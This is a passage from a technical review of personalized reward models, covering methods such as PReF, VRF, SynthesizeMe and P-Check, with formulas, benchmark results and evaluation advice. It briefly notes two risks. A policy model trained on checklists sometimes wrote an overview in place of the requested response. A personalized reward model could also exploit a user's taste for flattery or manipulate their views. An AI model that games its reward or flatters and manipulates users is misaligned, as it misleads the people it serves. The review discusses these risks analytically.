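The sum runs over past comparisons, p is the predicted probability for each, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty about a possible new comparison is then

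√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose the two responses in each of ten past comparisons differed by one point on the first component and not at all on the second, with p = 0.5 every time and β = 0.1. H is then 2.6 for the first component and 0.1 for the second. Another comparison of the same kind has an uncertainty of 0.62, while one whose responses differ by one point on only the second component has an uncertainty of 3.16. PReF therefore steers a language model to write two responses that differ only on the second component, and the user compares them. In a test on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked better than 40 random ones.

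Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 of them by giving each two traits, such as preferring short responses, and having a language model play each one. PReF scored 77% after five answers from a user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80% at the same points, and PAL never got above 61%. (These figures are described as AUC in the paper's text but as win rates in the caption.) Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM, but its participants rarely judged the same responses, so the researchers had language models add 50 simulated judgments per prompt.

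Twenty-eight volunteers then tested PReF. Each made 15 comparisons, from which the system learned their weights, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized version of it. They chose the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is the most direct evidence in this line of work, because real people judged answers made for them. But some of the advantage could come from changes that nearly everyone likes. Showing each volunteer answers fitted to someone else would have separated the effect of those changes from that of personalization.

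PReF may also depend on choosing its own questions. When Lee and colleagues gave it nine ready-made comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user, it predicted 81.1% of choices among the most varied users, nine points below the pooled model. It reached 94.4% for users seen in training, so it probably overfitted.

### More people or more answers from each

A developer collecting data to learn the components has to decide whether to recruit more people or ask each of them more questions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, worked out how each choice affects the error. Their Reward Feature Models use the same weighted sum as PReF. The bound limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population:

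gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 g m (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here m is the number of people, n is the number of comparisons from each, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. W is the variance of the loss among one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and B is the variance between people's average losses. The loss runs from 0 to 1. More comparisons per person shrink W/n but leave B alone, and only more people can reduce its effect. With made-up but plausible values of W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

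| People | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same 100 people barely helps, and even an unlimited number would leave a gap of 0.042. Spreading the same 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 people more than halves the gap. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each person answers one question, but a developer who wants to learn how people differ needs at least several answers from each, because one answer can't distinguish a lasting taste from a passing whim. The bound also holds only for a fixed model. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues add a term that grows with the flexibility of the models under consideration.

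They tested the approach on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled with the choices of simulated people. Each simulated person liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, the model predicted around 70% of their choices. An ordinary pooled reward model did not improve when its last layer was refitted to each person. The components evidently have to come from training that takes into account who gave each answer, since pooled training doesn't push the model to preserve information about what people disagree on.

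Barreto and colleagues also tested Reward Feature Models with public reward models standing in for groups of people. They left out one public model at a time, trained on the rest, and fitted the missing one from 50 comparisons. Reward Feature Models matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, the researchers had kept only examples on which at least three of the public models disagreed with the majority, so the test contained much more disagreement than ordinary data.

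### Inferring the weights without an optimizer

LoRe, PReF and Reward Feature Models all run a small optimization for each new person. In variational reward factorization, or VRF, Lee and colleagues train a network to produce the weights directly:

1. The network reads each of the person's comparisons and estimates where the person's taste lies on a map that everyone shares. It attaches a variance to each estimate to show how unsure it is.
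2. VRF averages the estimates, counting the surer ones more heavily. If one comparison suggests a position of 0.2 with a variance of 0.1 and another suggests 0.8 with a variance of 0.4, the average is 0.32 with a variance of 0.08.
3. Each reward component also has a position and a variance on the map. The closer a component is to the person, the larger its weight.

VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the components disagree. Suppose a person weights two components equally, and their margins are 3 and −1. The average margin is 1, which would normally give a predicted preference of 0.73. VRF divides the average by √(1 + π × variance / 8), and the variance here is 4, so the prediction falls to 0.65.

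For new people, VRF was more accurate than the pooled model, by 95.1% to 90.5% on the most varied PersonalLLM users, 62.4% to 60.4% on the Reddit summaries and 61.6% to 60.2% on PRISM. People in the PRISM test contributed about ten comparisons each. The small gain on PRISM depended on the cautious loss. Without it, accuracy fell to 58.1%, below the pooled model. The probabilities improved more than the rankings; calibration error on PRISM fell from 0.084 to 0.027.

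Once the language model has read a person's comparisons, VRF also computes the weights faster, in 0.6 milliseconds compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that use an optimizer. For a million people, VRF would take about 10 minutes and the other methods 23 to 32 hours.

### Using responses that nobody has labeled

Labels from one person are scarce, but a language model can write any number of responses. Xu and colleagues devised PerSPL to learn from these responses by guessing what each person would think of them. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so PerSPL adds a centering penalty like the one described earlier, which pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero.

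For each person, PerSPL then estimates the probability that a response with a given score is one the person chose. If that probability is very high or very low, PerSPL labels the response as liked or disliked and adds it to the training data. It leaves out the rest, retrains and repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues tested this on PersonalLLM, the Reddit summaries, 38 frequent voters from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2, which has human ratings of qualities such as correctness but simulated users who weigh them differently. The table gives accuracy for new people:

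| Test | Comparisons per new person | Pooled | LoRe | PerSPL without unlabeled responses | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 9 | 89.0% | 94.0% | | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training user | 50 | 65.2% | 67.7% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
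| Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% | | 81.0% |

PerSPL scored highest throughout, but the unlabeled responses contributed little of its lead. They raised scores for new people by 0 to 0.6 points on HelpSteer2 and the summaries. Scores for people with more labels rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Most of the lead over LoRe must come from other training choices, since both methods use the same scoring formula. Without the centering penalty, adding unlabeled responses lowered scores for people in the training set by three to six points.

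The pooled baseline is also weak. On HelpSteer2, the Skywork model scored 67.4% before any further training, four points higher than the pooled model that Xu and colleagues trained on its features. Some of the apparent benefit of personalization may therefore come from better training.

### How much of the gain is personal

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate what a model has learned about everyone from what it has learned about each person. They split the weights in two:

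w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Everyone shares w̄, and δ_u is how person u differs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. Comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the personal weights contribute.

On Community Alignment, the full model scored about 67%, three points more than the Skywork reward model that supplied its features. LoRe scored 61%, although it had predicted 99.5% of its training pairs correctly. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the personal weights from the full model, its accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain over Skywork came from the shared part. People with more than 250 comparisons benefited no more than the others.

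The method also did not help people who were new to it. After five comparisons, fitting a person's weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared weights. With up to 50 comparisons, fitting neither lowered nor raised accuracy. On PRISM, too, weights fitted to a person predicted their choices about as well as weights fitted to someone else.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. On simulated people with opposing preferences, a person's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while the best shared weights predicted only 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But in both tests they generated the preferences from the same hidden states that the method uses to predict them, so the results can't show whether those hidden states contain the information that a real person's taste depends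 on.

There is some reason to doubt this, because the hidden states came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found that features from pooled training could not be adapted to individuals. Lee and colleagues retrained the language model itself, but gained only 1.4 points on PRISM. The obvious next experiment is to train the whole model on Community Alignment, with each answer linked to the person who gave it, and then set the personal weights to zero. Until someone does this, a developer should expect personal weights to add a point or two on ordinary requests, and possibly nothing.

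### People whose tastes the components miss

The weights can only combine the components in V. Suppose these components measure formality and length, and a new person cares only about whether an answer gives its sources. If two answers are equally formal and long but only one gives its sources, every difference in z is zero, so the model predicts an even chance that the person prefers either one, whatever the weights are.

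The result can be worse when the answers do differ in length. Longer answers often have more sources, so the fit can treat the person's preference for sources as a preference for length. Best-of-N sampling will then select long answers even when they have no sources.

A rough formula shows how much accuracy this costs. Let θ be the angle between the person's true reward direction and the nearest one that the components can form. If the differences between responses point in every direction equally often, the best possible weights pick the right response in a share of pairs equal to

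1 − θ / 180°

At an angle of 60 degrees that share is 67%, and at 90 degrees it is 50%. More comparisons from the same person help the fit approach this limit but can't raise it. LoRe has a tighter limit than the others because it doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't represent some people whose direction V contains.

Adding components lowers the angle but increases the number of weights to estimate. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six components. Lee and colleagues got their best results with eight or 12. Recruiting more varied people for the original training probably helps more than adding components, since a taste that nobody in the data has can't become a component.

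A developer can look for these people by holding back a few answers from everyone. Five answers are too few to judge one person's fit, but together they can reveal a group for whom the personal weights do no better than the shared ones. The system should use the shared weights for that group until it has better components. People who can say what they want could also describe it in writing for a generative reward model.

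### The dispute over personal rewards

The basic argument for personal rewards follows from what pooling does to disagreement: people with firm minority preferences keep getting the majority's answers.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that because annotators are disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, a pooled reward applies their norms to everyone else. If 40% of people hold the minority view on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and directness, about 6% hold it on all three, and a pooled model gets all three wrong for them. Gârbacea argues that personalization would serve such people better without making anyone else worse off.

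The results above don't yet support that last claim. Fitting weights to five answers made predictions slightly worse for the average new person in Community Alignment. The 15% to 30% gains from personalization that Gârbacea cites come from LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text generation, so they don't show that personal reward models predict people's choices better.

The most serious objections to personalization are about what happens if it works. The preferred answers in preference data tend to be the more agreeable ones. A reward model fitted to one person's choices can learn that person's weakness for agreement, and reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling will then exploit it. Gârbacea acknowledges that such a system could learn which arguments and emotional appeals work on someone, gradually change what the person wants, and reveal sensitive facts such as political views or health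 conditions.

A reward model fitted to one person could also narrow what that person sees. If it selects answers the person already likes, their next comparisons will be between answers of that kind, and the system will learn nothing about the alternatives. PReF partly counters this by choosing questions about differences it has little data on. But this helps only while it is asking questions, and a product that learns from everyday clicks would not have that protection.

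Gârbacea replies that pooling also manipulates people, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This criticism of pooled models is fair, but it doesn't make personal ones safer. More usefully, Gârbacea proposes limiting what a system may personalize. The system could adjust style, tone, length and level of expertise. Value-laden topics would need safeguards such as user control, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone.

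A preference about style can also affect accuracy. Gârbacea treats a preference for confident answers as a legitimate difference between people, but a confident answer to a medical question is misleading when the answer is uncertain. A reward model that learns this preference from questions about recipes will also apply it to questions about symptoms, because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

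Enforcing the limits is also harder than one might expect from the short list of weights. Eldagla and colleagues point out that many different versions of V and w_u produce identical scores. A single column therefore has no fixed meaning, and a developer cannot count on finding the component that rewards agreement and removing it. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handmade features for qualities such as safety and factuality. A developer could give those features the same weights for everyone and let people adjust only the rest, although the learned components might still pick up some of the same qualities.

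Another option is to cap the personal part of the score:

r_u = r_general + c × tanh(personal score)

The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the personal part can change the margin between two responses by less than 2c. With c = 0.5, a person's taste can decide between two answers that the general model scores within a point of each other, but it cannot overturn a larger margin. None of the studies here tested a cap like this. The cap protects people only as well as the general model does, so it would not correct a general model that already scores flattery highly.

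## Giving the reward model a person's history or written criteria

Eight personal weights can adjust a score, but neither the user nor the developer can read a taste off them. A developer can instead keep one reward model for everyone and put information about the person into its input, as past choices, a written summary, or criteria for the question at hand. Suppose a person has made four comparisons:

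| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | Five numbered steps | A chatty paragraph |
| Is coffee bad for the heart? | What studies found and what is still uncertain | Reassurance that coffee is fine |
| Can you write a birthday message for a colleague? | Two warm lines | Two warm paragraphs |
| Which of these laptops should I buy? | A list of differences | A recommendation |

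The person now asks whether to move some savings into a fixed-rate account. Draft A is short and friendly and recommends moving the money. Draft B is longer, compares interest, access and penalties, and explains what would change the answer. The person would probably prefer B, even though they have liked short answers before.

### Raw history

The simplest system puts all four questions, each with both answers and its label, before the new question. The reward model then has to infer that the laptop choice is relevant here and the birthday message mostly isn't.

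General reward models make poor use of a person's history. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave these models up to ten of a person's past posts, picked by a search model for their relevance to the new question. The models were less accurate with the posts than with no information about the person. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and test inputs. The models learned to score a response to a given prompt, and old posts about other problems are neither part of the question nor instructions for answering it.

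If the mismatch were the only problem, training with profiles should fix it. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalized reward model with and without profiles and tested each in three subject areas. With Llama-3.1-8B, profiles helped in 12 of the 15 comparisons and raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, they helped in only five and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average. Some mismatch remained, because the training data came from a different source than the test data. Also, for at least three of the five methods, the profile was a summary of the person's past questions rather than the questions themselves.

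Past comparisons contain more information than past posts because they show what the person preferred, but a reward model may not use those preferences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models that read four of a simulated person's comparisons before scoring a new pair of responses. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the history, keeping only swaps that implied the opposite preference on the new pair. A model that used the labels should have changed its choice, but the models changed only 14% of the choices they had gotten right before the swap.

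The models did make some use of the history. On one dataset, including it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new pairs reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. Telling a model to pay attention to the labels made little difference on one dataset and reduced the share of changed choices from 21% to 8% on another.

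These models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and larger judges may use the labels better. Developers can easily run the same swap test on any judge. If the judge still prefers draft B after all four labels in the example are reversed, the history probably didn't cause that preference.

### Writing comparisons into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training, uses each past comparison to change some of the reward model's weights for one person. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be lists of the model's internal numbers at the last token of the chosen and rejected responses. Let v be a direction derived from the scoring layer's weights. Each comparison changes a weight matrix W to

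W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is the step size, set to 0.5. When the model later scores a draft whose internal numbers are k, the comparisons together change the matrix's output by

η v × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

The sum is positive if the draft resembles the chosen responses more than the rejected ones. Suppose the products of k with the four chosen responses add up to 2.0 for draft B, and those with the rejected responses add up to 1.2. The output then moves by 0.5 × (2.0 − 1.2) = 0.4 times v, which raises the score if v points toward higher rewards. Swapping all four labels would move it by −0.4 times v instead. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, swapping every label exactly reverses the history's effect on the reward margin.

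This resembles the first update when fitting personal weights, except that the step doesn't shrink when the model already predicts the choice correctly. It also needs no optimizer at scoring time. The developer trains the reward model beforehand to use such changes. The system can then score new drafts without including the past comparisons in the input.

The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first dataset has two types of simulated user and the second has four. Each type cares about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

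| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| Past comparisons in the input | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| Learned written summary (PLUS) | 51.76% | 58.86% | 50.65% |
| Fitted personal weights (MRM) | 69.55% | 59.40% | 58.23% |
| Temporary weights | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

Across both base models, temporary weights beat the best alternative by an average of 3.9 points. They also changed 78% of choices in the label-swapping test. The largest gains over raw history came from the dataset with two user types, where four comparisons only need to show which type a person is. Real tastes don't fall into two types, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the method on real people.

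### A written summary of the person

Four comparisons fit many explanations. The person may have chosen the laptop list because it was a list, because it gave facts, or because it didn't tell them what to buy. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, developed a way to test such explanations before writing them into a summary, which they call a persona:

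1. A language model reads a past question and its two answers without seeing the label. It explains which answer the person might prefer and predicts the choice. The system discards explanations that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the person's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same person.
2. The language model turns those explanations into a persona. An automatic optimizer has already improved the instructions for this step, using data from other people.
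3. With the persona in its prompt, the model repeats the first step to find the past comparisons that are most useful as examples. The judge then receives the persona and these examples.

For the person in the example, the persona might be: "Prefers brief, organized answers. Wants evidence instead of reassurance and likes to make their own decisions." Most of this favors draft B, but "brief" favors draft A, and the persona doesn't show which preference matters more for a question about savings.

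Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants, holding out half of each group for testing. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, questions that left room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. The last column below is for a pooled reward model of the same size.

| Test and judge | No history | Persona | Examples | Both | Pooled reward model |
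|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 8B | 53.70% | 57.39% | 55.11% | 57.92% | 68.31% |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 70B | 56.69% | 53.70% | 61.97% | 61.97% | 71.48% |
| PRISM, Llama 8B | 52.80% | 53.66% | 54.93% | 53.30% | 64.29% |
| PRISM, Llama 70B | 54.35% | 53.84% | 57.76% | 56.99% | 63.50% |

With the 70B judge, only the examples improved accuracy. The persona alone lowered it slightly, and adding the persona to the examples never helped. The persona was more useful to the 8B judge, especially when it was written using instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimized on the 70B model. With those instructions, the full method reached 61.62% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 55.24% on PRISM. The judges' margins of error are about four points on Chatbot Arena and just over one on PRISM.

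Pooled training helped much more than either kind of personal information. Adding the personas and examples to the pooled reward model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. A developer with thousands of comparisons from many users should therefore train on them before describing each person.

One reason for the small gains may be that the personas weren't very specific to each person. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that the 70B model's personas strongly matched the right person's statement 56% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time. Common themes in the Chatbot Arena personas included analytical depth, structure and accuracy, which many people want.

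For Chatbot Arena users with two to 15 past comparisons, each additional comparison raised the 70B judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points. But the method did not always help stronger judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.13% to 66.37% on Chatbot Arena, though it rose by about a point on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data.

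### Criteria for the question at hand

With written criteria, the judge has less to infer. It can check whether an answer compares the penalties for early withdrawal, for example, instead of having to learn that the person likes evidence.

Ma and colleagues trained a language model, called a planner, to write such criteria. Its training data contained questions, people's past posts and the points each person wanted an answer to cover. At test time, the planner received the person's history and the new question. The reward model received the planner's criteria, the question and the responses, but not the history. Using the criteria recovered the accuracy lost with raw profiles and often raised it above the accuracy without any profile.

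The benchmark suits this approach because its chosen responses were written to meet a person's criteria and its rejected responses were written to avoid them. Given the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response 98% to 99% of the time. This shows that a judge can apply good criteria, but people's real choices may not follow their criteria so closely.

Seo and Lee (2026), in *P-CHECK*, tested whether language models can identify a person's criteria separately from whether judges can use them. For each of 100 people, they gave language models the person's history, a new question and two checklists, one justifying the person's choice and one justifying the opposite choice. The models picked the right checklist 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. But judges given a correct checklist predicted 81% to 87% of choices, compared with 66% to 69% with a correct persona and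 52% to 57% with neither. The correct checklists came from the person's choices on the same question, which a working system wouldn't have, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy to expect in practice.

Their method, P-Check, therefore trains a small model to write the checklists:

1. GPT-4o-mini summarizes each person's history. For each labeled pair, it then writes criteria that the chosen response meets and the rejected one does not.
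2. The system finds three people with very different preferences and generates the answers they might want. These help to separate personal taste from general quality.
3. A judge scores every response from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The system then works out which criteria distinguish the chosen response from the others.
4. Llama-3.2-3B learns to write the criteria from the summary and the question, labeling each one essential, important or optional.

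The third step removes one criterion at a time. Suppose the chosen response scores 9, 8 and 8 on three criteria, while the other responses average 3, 4 and 8. The others reach 15/25, or 60%, of the chosen response's total. Without the first criterion they reach 12/16, or 75%, so its importance is the increase, 0.15. Without the second they reach 65%, for an importance of 0.05. Without the third they reach 41%, so that criterion was narrowing the gap and gets a weight of zero.

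For the savings question, the finished model might produce this checklist. The scores and numerical weights are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares interest, access and penalties | Essential (3) | 3 | 9 |
| Explains what would change the answer | Important (2) | 2 | 8 |
| Leaves the decision to the person | Important (2) | 2 | 9 |
| Is brief | Optional (1) | 9 | 5 |
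| Weighted total | | 26 | 66 |

Brevity still counts, but it can't outweigh the comparison the person needs.

Seo and Lee trained the checklist writer on PRISM and tested it on new people from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and BESPOKE, a benchmark of personalized answers with human annotations. These are the results with an 8B Llama judge:

| Information for the judge | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
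| None | 52.80% | 53.56% | 55.46% |
| SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 55.24% | 58.83% | 54.67% |
| Free-form reasoning about the person | 55.47% | 55.84% | 61.35% |
| P-Check without the importance scores | 59.98% | 58.46% | 66.68% |
| P-Check | 65.11% | 61.56% | 75.48% |

The free-form version used the same information about each person, so the checklist format and its weights account for much of the gain. A better judge, GPT-4o, did not raise the score on PRISM (64.83% with the checklists) but raised it by almost eight points on Chatbot Arena.

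Seo and Lee didn't compare P-Check with an ordinary pooled reward model. Ryan and colleagues trained one that scored 64.29% on the same PRISM test, less than a point below P-Check. On Chatbot Arena, their model beat P-Check by almost seven points, but unlike P-Check, it was trained on comparisons from that site. The two approaches could be combined, since a pooled reward model can also take criteria as input, but neither study tested this.

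*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that anyone who proposes a personalized reward model should show that its accuracy improves the generated answers. P-Check meets this standard on the BESPOKE benchmark. When it picked the best of ten responses from an 8B Llama model, the quality score rose from 51.55 to 59.76, compared with 52.06 when a judge with a SynthesizeMe persona chose.

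*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the criteria to the task instead of the person, and uses preference pairs to train a model that can score responses individually. It would use different criteria for a legal summary and a joke, but the same criteria for two lawyers who asked for the same summary. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid reducing a person's varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles. It infers a persona for the situation, writes a scoring rubric from it, and also draws on the preferences of similar users. This could help with a new user who has made only four choices, but it may also attribute other people's tastes to that user.

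Written criteria can fail in ways that a preference label cannot. Seo and Lee acknowledge that a wrong criterion directly distorts the score. A policy model's response can also satisfy a checklist without being useful. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that in early experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. For the savings question, the model might write that it will compare penalties but not name any.

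### Cost, transparency and privacy

| Form | Cost | What the person can see | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Long input for every draft | The past choices, but not what the model made of them | The judge receives every past question and answer |
| Temporary weights | One pass over the history, then short inputs | Nothing readable | The system still needs the history to compute the weights |
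| Persona | Many model calls once, then short inputs | A description that the person can correct | Fewer details, but possibly sensitive inferences |
| Criteria | A new checklist for every question, then a judgment of each draft | What the judge looked for and how each draft scored | The judge could receive only what the question requires |

If each answer has 250 tokens and each question 50, the four comparisons in the example add 2,200 tokens to the input. A system that scores eight drafts processes that text eight times unless it can reuse the computation. Temporary weights avoid this, and Wang and colleagues found that they made scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as using raw history. SynthesizeMe requires more initial computation. For someone with ten comparisons, its two rounds of ten trials could take up to about 200 model calls. Sending past examples along with the persona also makes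 the input longer. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* describes best-of-N sampling as too slow for personalized writing in any case.

A checklist is the most transparent form because the score comes directly from the listed criteria. A person who sees the criterion "leaves the decision to the person" can delete it when they want a recommendation. A developer can also block criteria that ask for agreement or unwarranted confidence, which is much harder with personal weights. A persona is just as readable, but it doesn't show which of its sentences influenced the judge.

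Raw history exposes the most about a person. The coffee question might hint at a heart condition, yet a judge would receive it with every later request, including one about savings. A persona could leave the question out but state the inference as a fact, such as "worries about heart disease". Seo and Lee therefore treat summaries as sensitive, like the histories themselves. P-Check sends the judge the summary as well as the checklist, so it loses some of the privacy that criteria could provide. A law firm or clinic could write the checklist on its own machines and send an outside judge only the checklist, question and drafts, though it should first test how much this reduces accuracy.

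Developers may be able to avoid collecting some personal data, such as demographic details. The 70B judge's accuracy was 54.35% without PRISM participants' demographic details and 53.89% with them. Examples of the participants' past choices raised it to 57.76%.

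## Testing a customized reward model

Every customized reward model needs the same four tests, however it was made, and developers should start with the one that takes the least effort. The first test measures preference accuracy on customized pairs held out of training. The second measures accuracy on general and safety pairs, and the third checks for shortcuts such as rewarding length. The fourth, which takes the most effort, is an experiment that uses the reward model to select a policy model's responses or to train the policy model. The first three tests can rule out a reward model, but only the fourth shows whether customization improves the answers people receive.

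### Accuracy on customized pairs

A test set is a small sample of the comparisons the model will face. If the model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 85% on 156 pairs, the size of Franzone and colleagues' legal test set, the margin is 5.6 points. The model's accuracy on similar pairs could easily be 80% or 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs:

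| Test pairs | Margin at 70% accuracy | Margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 156 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 300 | 5.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 3,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. Those 156 legal pairs came from only ten questions, and a model that misreads a question may get most of its pairs wrong. A standard correction replaces n with a smaller number:

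effective pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of pairs per question, and ρ measures how similar the model's results are within a question, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even a ρ of 0.1 makes the 156 pairs only as informative as 63 independent ones and widens the margin of error to 8.8 points. In tests of personalization, pairs are grouped by person instead of by question, because each person contributes several. A developer who doesn't know ρ can draw whole questions or people at random with replacement, recalculate the accuracy, repeat this a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

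When two models take the same test, only the pairs they disagree on help to compare them. Suppose model A ranks 85% of 156 pairs correctly and model B ranks 80%, a difference of eight pairs. If they disagree on 16 pairs, A is right on 12 and B on four. This is weak evidence that A is better, because two equally good models would split 16 disagreements at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. If they disagree on 48 pairs, A is right on 28 and B on 20. This is almost no evidence, because equally good models would split 48 disagreements at least that unevenly about 31% of the time.

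Inconsistent labels also limit a reward model's measured accuracy. A developer can estimate this limit by asking the same expert to judge some pairs again a few weeks later. Suppose the expert makes the same choice on 85% of them. If the changes are random mistakes that are equally likely on every pair, about 8% of the labels in each round are wrong, and a perfect reward model would score about 92%.

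### General and safety pairs

Developers should run the same general and safety tests on the customized model and the original, and report each category separately, because an overall score can hide harmful preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reported that two reward models that had come to prefer harmful advice lost only about five points overall on *RewardBench 2* (2025). Small safety tests can also mislead. For a perfect score on 50 pairs, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better near 0% or 100%, gives a range of 93% to 100% for the true accuracy.

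Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they can't show what happens when the questions, the writers or the annotators change. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) with three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels pairs for a larger one. This setup is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

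For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the training pairs, using the original labels. The small model then labeled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned from those labels. Le and colleagues tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the category. They averaged three runs. These are the results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

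| Model and labels | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original labels | 74.03% | 63.89% | 52.96% |
| 8B, small model's labels | 75.74% | 68.69% | 54.42% |
| 8B, small model's labels, with anchoring | 77.60% | 71.82% | 61.15% |
| 8B, original labels | 79.34% | 73.50% | 60.98% |

The 8B model trained on the small model's labels scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3 but 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, which is close to chance. An 8B model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 72.64% there.

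The improvements mostly carried over to new data, although the paper's title suggests that they disappear. Across both model families, the larger model beat its small teacher in 22 of 24 transfers to another dataset. It led by an average of 2.4 points on the other datasets, but only 1.2 points on the one it was trained on. The clearest exception was a Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless, which gained 3.1 points on that dataset and nothing on RAIL, a dataset labeled by responsible-AI criteria.

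Accuracy itself fell, and better labels would not have prevented most of the drop. Models trained on one dataset's original labels scored an average of 5.2 points lower on a second dataset than models trained on the second dataset. Using the small model's labels added only 1.15 points to this gap. The datasets differ widely. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. People labeled both of these datasets, while GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback.

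Part of the gap may not be an error, since a model that has learned one group's preferences should disagree with a group with different ones. A developer therefore also needs to test the model on a second source that reflects the same preferences, such as memos from another office of the same law firm or stories submitted to the magazine the following year. A large drop in accuracy on pairs from that source would suggest that the model had learned features specific to the original source.

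As a remedy, Le and colleagues propose the anchoring shown in the table, which adds a penalty to the training loss for moving the hidden states of the response tokens away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. Anchoring reduced the average gap on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points and added about 14% to training time. When the reward models picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses, it raised the share of correct picks by 2.2 points. It did not bring a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 up to the level of its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, where the model scored 56.82% and the teacher 59.43%. Anchoring might also protect safety margins during customization, but they did not test that.

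### Shortcuts

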